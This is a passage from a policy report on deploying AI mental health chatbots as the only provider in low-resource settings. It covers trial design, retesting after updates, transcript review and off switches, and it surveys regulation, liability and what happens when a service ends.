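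The scores agreed only moderately with clinicians' ratings, though clinicians agreed with each other even less. Clinicians should therefore read a sample of the conversations. The characters also can't represent every language and culture, and the researchers tested the underlying models rather than finished products. A ministry would need to draw on local counselors' experience to create characters who mix languages and write short, vague messages. It should test the whole system, including whether an alert arrives on the nurse's phone. Even if the system missed none of 300 simulated emergencies, its true miss rate could still be 1%.

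**Supervised pilot.** A pilot with real users mainly tests the arrangements around the software. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off a safety alert, staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and nobody needed further contact. A pilot of 200 people with the same rate would produce 16 alerts, which is too few to show that the system works at night or on holidays. The team should add drills, such as a 2 a.m. alert that only the organizers know is fake. It should also recruit people who share a phone or have difficulty reading, even if that slows the pilot down.

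**Randomized comparison.** This stage tests whether people get better. Staff can still answer alerts, so a good result supports monitored treatment.

The last stage tests how well people do without staff support. Everyone gets the tool, and half are randomly assigned to a version without routine checks, reminders from staff or follow-up calls. If those people do about as well as the others, the ministry has evidence that the tool can be used unattended. In the pooled self-help trials, guidance lowered PHQ-9 depression scores by about 0.8 points, and a trial needs about 1,260 people per group to detect the loss of a benefit that size.

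Withdrawing protection from people who may become suicidal is the hardest part to justify. Researchers who can see that someone is in danger have to act, but then the tool is no longer working alone. A reasonable compromise is to keep an emergency team that steps in only when a life seems to be at risk, and to count every rescue as a failure of the unattended tool. Under this rule, the 15 safety interventions in the Therabot trial would have counted as possible failures instead of being hidden by a good average result.

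Participants would need to know when the team will step in, which may reassure them in a way that an unattended tool couldn't. The trial should start with people who have mild or moderate symptoms and no recent suicidal thoughts. If it includes no one else, its result supports unattended use only for that group.

### What to measure, and for how long

The main outcome could be the average PHQ-9 score three months after people join, as in most of the lay counseling trials. Researchers should also report how many people got worse by five points or more and how many still score at least 10. They should ask about suicide attempts, daily functioning, violence at home and visits to a clinic or healer. Mondai's summary of the Delft workshop adds social connection and emotional dependence on the tool.

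Interviewers who don't know which treatment a person received should collect the answers by phone or in person, so that the data include people who stop using the app. Further interviews at six and twelve months would detect relapse and harms that develop slowly, such as dependence.

A board independent of the company should see the results as they come in and have the power to stop the trial. It should be more reluctant to stop for success than for harm. Excellent results after 200 people may be due to chance, and stopping then would leave the safety questions unanswered.

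### Testing again after an update

During a trial that recruits for a year and follows people for another, the company may replace the underlying model several times. Repeating the trial after every update is impossible, but ignoring updates would mean relying on evidence about a different product. In simulations by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, newer models generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, but Grok was an exception.

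The amount of retesting should depend on what an update changes. For a small edit to an exercise, the developer could repeat the simulated conversations and have a clinician read the new text. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes similar checks, which compare versions before and after launch to see whether updates improve or degrade the replies.

A new underlying model needs more testing than simulations alone. After the simulations, the company could give it to a random 5% of users while staff read their conversations, and keep everyone else on the old version. A service with 40,000 users would have 2,000 people on the new model, enough to notice if they were recovering less often. This is much cheaper than the original trial because the users are already there, but the old version must remain available. If the company changes the treatment itself, or removes staff who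 were present in the trial, the ministry should ask for a new randomized trial.

Testers should compare each new version with the one used in the trial as well as the one just before it. Ten updates could each make the tool slightly worse and still pass if each were compared only with the previous version. Even a scripted tool that nobody has edited needs rechecking when local services change, such as when the helpline gets a new number or the nurse who answers the alerts leaves.

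## Who watches the tool, and who answers for harm?

Testing a new version can show whether an update made a tool worse, but not how the tool responds to users from week to week. Lay counselors have supervisors who check how they treat their clients. The equivalent for software is oversight, in which people check the tool while it is in use and can correct or stop it. A ministry has to decide who will do this and who will answer for any harm the tool still causes.

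### Reading 1% of the conversations

Suppose people have 50,000 conversations with a tool each week, and the ministry wants staff to read 1% of them. At 10 minutes each, 500 conversations take about 83 hours a week, which is full-time work for two or three people. Counselors could use the same hours to give about 850 people a year six sessions each, so the reading has to be worth giving up that care.

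A random sample is good for finding common faults, such as advice that users can't afford to follow, but it can easily miss rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous reply, there would be 50 a week, and reviewers would see none of them in about 60% of weeks. Software can search all 50,000 conversations for warning signs and pass the worst to a person. But it only finds the kinds of problem that someone thought to look for, so reviewers need a random sample too. They might read 400 conversations chosen at random and 100 that the software flagged. Other staff would still have to answer urgent alerts the same day.

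Small language groups need special attention. The table shows what reviewers could conclude about five languages if they found no faults in a 1% random sample.

| Share of conversations | Conversations a week | Number read | Fault rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30,000 | 300 | 1% |
| 25% | 12,500 | 125 | 2% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50 | 6% |
| 4% | 2,000 | 20 | 14% |
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 45% |

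If staff instead read 100 random conversations in each of the five languages, the limit would be about 3% for every language, and the reading would still take 83 hours. Reviewers have to know the languages, because machine translation can hide the mistakes they are looking for. They also shouldn't read conversations from their own district, because they might recognize a neighbor even without a name.

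### Outcomes, complaints and an off switch

Transcripts don't show whether people recover, so staff should phone a random sample of everyone who signed up, including people who no longer use the tool. With 100 completed interviews a month, they could estimate the share who still have at least moderate depression to within about 10 percentage points, or to within about 5 with 400 interviews. If the share is well above the trial's, the ministry needs to find out why.

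People also need a way to complain outside the app. A woman who can't write, or whose husband reads her phone, should be able to tell a nurse or call a free number. Relatives should be able to complain too, since someone in a manic episode may be happy with the chatbot even if it is harming them. Complaints should go to someone the company doesn't pay.

This checking only helps if someone can act on it, so the ministry's contract should name a person who can stop the tool at any hour, without the company's agreement. Stopping it completely would cut off people who rely on it, so that person should also be able to take smaller steps, such as closing the tool to new users or replacing its generated replies with a fixed script and the clinic's number. The company should rehearse each step before launch.

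### Who can do this where specialists are few?

The median low-income country has about one psychiatrist and one psychologist per million people. A country of 20 million would therefore have around 40 specialists, and reading 500 conversations a week would take 5% of their combined working time. Lay counselors could do the first reading. If they passed one conversation in ten to a specialist who spent 15 minutes on each, the specialist would need about 12.5 hours a week. Nobody has tested this arrangement, but the Kenyan school caseworkers usually agreed with a clinical expert about how much danger a student was in.

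The company could also check its own product. In November 2025, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss generative AI for mental health. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, proposed that developers test their tools continually while the agency audits how they do it. This would save a regulator a lot of work, but the regulator would still need enough expertise to notice bad testing.

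Two speakers from MIT wanted companies to give independent researchers access to the software so that the researchers could test it with simulated crises. A ministry could write this requirement into its contract at little cost and ask a university to do the testing.

Another speaker's company has licensed counselors step in when a conversation suggests abuse or danger. Asked how to stop firms from hiring too few counselors, he said rules should require enough licensed staff for the number of users and hold those staff accountable. In a country with 40 specialists, such rules would limit the number of users or force the company to hire abroad.

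A regional team is probably the best way for small countries to monitor the tool. Swahili and Hausa are each spoken in several countries, so one group of reviewers could serve several ministries and share a few specialists. It could also notice when the same fault appeared in three countries. But the team can't visit anyone, and each country's privacy law has to allow it to read the conversations. Each ministry would still need its own person with the power to stop the tool.

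*Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (WHO, 2026) describes a planned consortium of leading institutions across all six WHO regions to help countries adopt AI responsibly. The consortium might advise countries on how to set up oversight, but WHO doesn't say it would read transcripts every week.

### What WHO recommends

WHO issued guidance in 2024 on large AI models in health care. According to the summary in UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, governments should assign an agency to assess and approve these models, "as resources permit". Once an organization has deployed a model on a large scale, independent auditors should check its effects and publish the results for different types of user, for example by age, race or disability. A ministry in a country with many languages should add language to that list.

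The words "as resources permit" are realistic, but they leave the poorest countries with the least protection. Gavi's *AI risks in global health 'must be accounted for'* reports WHO's concern that health systems in low- and middle-income countries could come to depend on models that nobody maintains or updates properly. AuntMinnie's *WHO* reports another WHO concern, that if a poor country's health ministry asks a model for advice, the model might recommend care that only suits a rich country.

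In January 2026, the Delft workshop of more than 30 experts, which WHO supported, produced three recommendations:

1. Governments, health systems and companies should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, including tools that nobody designed for mental health.
2. Anyone assessing or monitoring an AI product should measure its effects on mental health, including long-term effects such as emotional dependence.
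3. Developers should design mental health tools together with experts and people who have experienced mental illness, and adapt them to local culture and language.

The organizers' own account differs on the third point, which Mondai words as a call for tools designed to link therapists and AI. That link would be hard to make in a district without therapists. Neither version endorses or rules out an AI tool as the only provider. One participant, Caroline Figueroa, said the field urgently needs agreed systems for crisis referral and accountability, which a ministry would need first.

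El Plural's *La inteligencia artificial puede escucharte, pero no es tu psicóloga* (2026) reports a further WHO warning that AI could widen access to psychological care yet leave out the people who need it most.

### Where is sole provision legal?

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals can use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states.

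The law therefore bans AI treatment whether or not anyone monitors it. Therabot would be illegal in Illinois even if staff read every reply. Taken literally, the rule about mental states could also stop a therapist from using software that flags suicide risk. But the Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a company may be able to keep selling much the same software by describing it differently.

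The US FDA regulates products whose makers intend them to treat a psychiatric condition, but it has not authorized any that use generative AI. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for mental health. Moen writes for an app maker, but FDA's director of medical devices said in 2025 that the list, then shorter, included no such product.

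FDA's advisers considered several hypothetical products. The first was a chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The advisers thought it could expand access, but they wanted trials that started under clinicians' supervision and used a better comparison than a waiting list. They considered the same chatbot significantly riskier if sold without a prescription. For people with an existing diagnosis, they would consider nonprescription sale only in mild cases, and only with evidence as strong as for supervised use.

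The FDA's advisers were even more worried about a chatbot that diagnosed people itself. Diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses and recognizing suicidal thoughts, which they said current AI can't do reliably. They also feared that underserved groups would be given chatbots while others saw human clinicians. The FDA doesn't have to follow this advice, but a poor district could use it as the basis for a compromise in which a nurse sees each person once before they start. The nurse could do part of the prescriber's job even if the software provides all the treatment afterwards.

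FDA is still deciding on its rules. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Under the paper's approach, as described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), FDA would judge a device by how independently it acts and how serious its mistakes could be. An AI tool that is the only provider for people with depression would rank high on both.

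Holly Coole, who manages the UK medicines regulator's work on digital mental health, told the Delft workshop that the regulator considers how a product is marketed and used, as well as the purpose its maker states. The regulator has also advised the public to check whether a tool's medical claims have evidence behind them, whom it is for and how its makers tested it, according to HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026). This is sensible advice for someone choosing between products, but a ministry that offers everyone the same tool has to make these checks itself.

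India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 bar AI platforms from counseling patients or prescribing medicine, which only a doctor may do. The guidelines cover doctors and telemedicine services, so it is less clear whether they apply to a self-help app with no doctor involved. India also regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat illness.

A 2014 law in Kenya requires counselors and psychologists to register, but it does not cover software. The country's Data Protection Act of 2019 may matter more, because it allows only a health care provider, someone working under a provider's responsibility, or a person bound by professional secrecy to process health data. A foreign company that ran a chatbot without the backing of a Kenyan clinic could have trouble meeting that condition.

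Brazil has had rules for medical software since 2022. They cover tools intended to treat depression but exclude software for general well-being.

| Place | Can an AI tool legally be someone's only provider? |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Not if anyone offers it as therapy; self-help that makes no such claim is exempt |
| United States (federal) | Not yet for generative AI sold as treatment; wellness products need no authorization |
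| United Kingdom | Possibly, if it meets the rules for medical devices |
| India | Not as part of a telemedicine service; unclear for self-help apps |
| Kenya | No explicit ban in these two laws, but a health provider may have to take responsibility for the data |
| Brazil | Possibly, if it meets the rules for medical software; wellness products are outside them |

The Indian, Kenyan and Brazilian rules all predate ChatGPT, so a ministry should get a written opinion from its regulator before launch. Approval may also mean little if nobody closely examines what the state is buying. Privacy International's *Is Your Doctor an App Now?*, a November 2026 study of India, Indonesia, Thailand and the UK, calls for more thorough assessment of private companies' digital tools before public health services use them. People tend to trust a tool their clinic recommends, whether or not anyone there has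 examined it.

### What a ban does where there are no therapists

Supporters of the Illinois law have a serious argument, because where licensed therapists exist, a ban stops an insurer or employer from replacing them with a chatbot. According to Illinois House Democrats, one sponsor, Representative Syed, accused companies of cutting costs by giving complex care to "non-human providers" and said no saving could justify that.

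A ban can't protect access to therapists in a district that has none. People there will keep using general chatbots, which a ban like the one in Illinois probably wouldn't cover because they don't claim to provide therapy. They would lose only the products whose makers are willing to say what the products treat and test whether they work. A poor country that copied the Illinois text would also outlaw most lay counseling, because the exemption for peer support covers encouragement and guidance but not clinical treatment. The Friendship Bench, for example, uses unlicensed counselors to treat depression with problem-solving therapy.

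A ministry could ban false claims instead. No company could call its chatbot a therapist or imply that a clinician was watching, and no one could offer a tool as treatment without evidence and working oversight. The permission could expire after two or three years unless the ministry publicly renewed it. This is harder to enforce than an outright ban, and a country with no effective regulator might reasonably prefer the simpler rule. UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance* reports that experts at a WHO forum with participants from 105 countries concluded that weak institutions are a bigger obstacle to responsible AI than the technology.

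### Tools sold as wellness products

A company can often avoid medical rules by saying that its app helps with stress rather than depression, even though the people using it may be just as ill. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, told the FDA's advisers that the two categories overlap and that a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

Ash, made by Slingshot AI, is a good example. Derrick Hull of Slingshot told the same meeting that Ash is a low-risk wellness product for stress and relationship problems. He said users are repeatedly told that it can't diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care. Yet the study of Ash that Hull and colleagues published enrolled people with depression or anxiety scores of 10 or more. And someone whose only provider is Ash can't combine it with professional care, so they are using it against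 the company's instructions.

This matters most when a ministry or charity is the buyer. If the buyer gives a wellness app to people with depression, it is using the app as a treatment, even though the maker has never claimed it is one. If a user died, the maker could point to the label and say the buyer had misused the product. Before buying, the ministry or charity should ask the maker to state in writing that the tool is intended for people with depression who have no other care. If the maker refuses, the buyer should choose a different product.

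### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Suppose a man tells a tool that he plans to kill himself, nobody contacts him, and he dies. Any of four organizations could be at fault. The developer is the most obvious one to blame if the chatbot encouraged him, or if the developer had changed the model without telling anyone. The ministry may be at fault if it launched the tool in a language nobody had tested it in. So may a charity that ran the service and had promised to monitor it, or a clinic that had agreed to answer alerts but didn't answer this one.

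In most legal systems, a court would ask whether each of them owed the man a duty of care, whether it failed in that duty, and whether the failure caused his death. Causation is very hard to prove for suicide, because some people with depression die by suicide under any treatment. His family would also need the chat records, which are probably on a server abroad, and the terms of use may require the family to sue in a foreign court.

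The outside speakers at FDA's meeting didn't agree on who should be responsible. Jacobson thought the developer should be mainly responsible when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, said that in practice the organizations that deploy AI usually carry the liability, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice insurance. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that a company might use official authorization as a shield against people it had harmed.

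Fewer than one in ten countries surveyed by WHO's European office had clear rules on who is liable when AI in health care causes harm, according to DevelopmentAid's *WHO urges strong legal safeguards for AI in healthcare*. The surveyed countries are mostly richer than those where an AI tool is likely to be the only provider.

A ministry can fill some of the gap in responsibility for harm by contract. The developer would answer for the tool's replies and for any change it made without notice, carry insurance, preserve records after a death and accept the jurisdiction of local courts. The clinic would answer only for alerts it had agreed to take, during agreed hours. The ministry would answer for everything nobody else had accepted, including the decision to offer the tool. Without such a contract, the poorest party, often a small charity, may end up with risks it can't pay for.

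Developers can fairly object that unlimited liability would drive them out of the places that most need their tools. Among a million depressed users, some will die by suicide even if the tool never makes a mistake. It makes more sense to hold each party to specific duties, such as answering urgent alerts within an hour, than to make the developer pay for every death.

Families could still get nothing, because few of them can afford to sue. WHO's guidance calls for compensation when AI harms patients, and COVID-19 vaccines offer a precedent. A no-fault fund covered people in 92 poorer countries who had serious side effects from vaccines supplied through COVAX, a global sharing program. A levy of ten cents a dose paid for the fund. For an AI tool, a levy of ten cents per user per month would raise $120,000 a year from 100,000 users. Deciding who qualified would be harder than with a vaccine,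 but a panel could check whether the tool had given a dangerous reply or staff had missed an alert, without requiring proof that this caused the death.

### When the service ends

Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, had been tested in several trials before its maker shut it down on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General chatbots that made no medical claims had no such costs. Strict rules for products like Woebot can therefore leave people with untested chatbots, unless someone helps pay for testing.

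Closing a human service first makes this risk much worse. Context's *The (AI) therapist is in* reports that the US National Eating Disorders Association shut its eating disorder helpline in 2023 and withdrew its chatbot within days. Although the association said it had never meant the chatbot to replace the helpline, people who had relied on the helpline were left with neither.

A service can also end because the money runs out. At Mindsurf's price of about $1 per user per month, serving 10,000 users costs $120,000 a year. If the price doubled, the ministry would have to find another $120,000 or drop half the users. Donors can also withdraw suddenly, as the United States did in 2025 when it canceled most of its foreign aid programs. A generative tool often runs on another company's model, which that company can retire. A scripted tool is easier to keep running because the contract can require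 the maker to deposit a copy of the script and software with a third party, so that someone else can take over.

If a ministry withdraws a tool that it made people's only provider, it owes them time to finish a course of treatment, a copy of their safety plan and some help finding other care. Three months' notice would be reasonable, with no new users during that time. The ministry does not owe them the tool forever. In the Mexican trial, women who lost full access after three months did as well as those who kept it.

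It should also call the people who are still ill. If 10,000 users were as unwell as the Mexican women at follow-up, about 2,330 would have depression scores of 15 or more. Calling each of them for 15 minutes would take about 580 hours, or a month's work for four people. A bankrupt company won't pay for those calls, so the ministry should set the money aside before anyone signs up.
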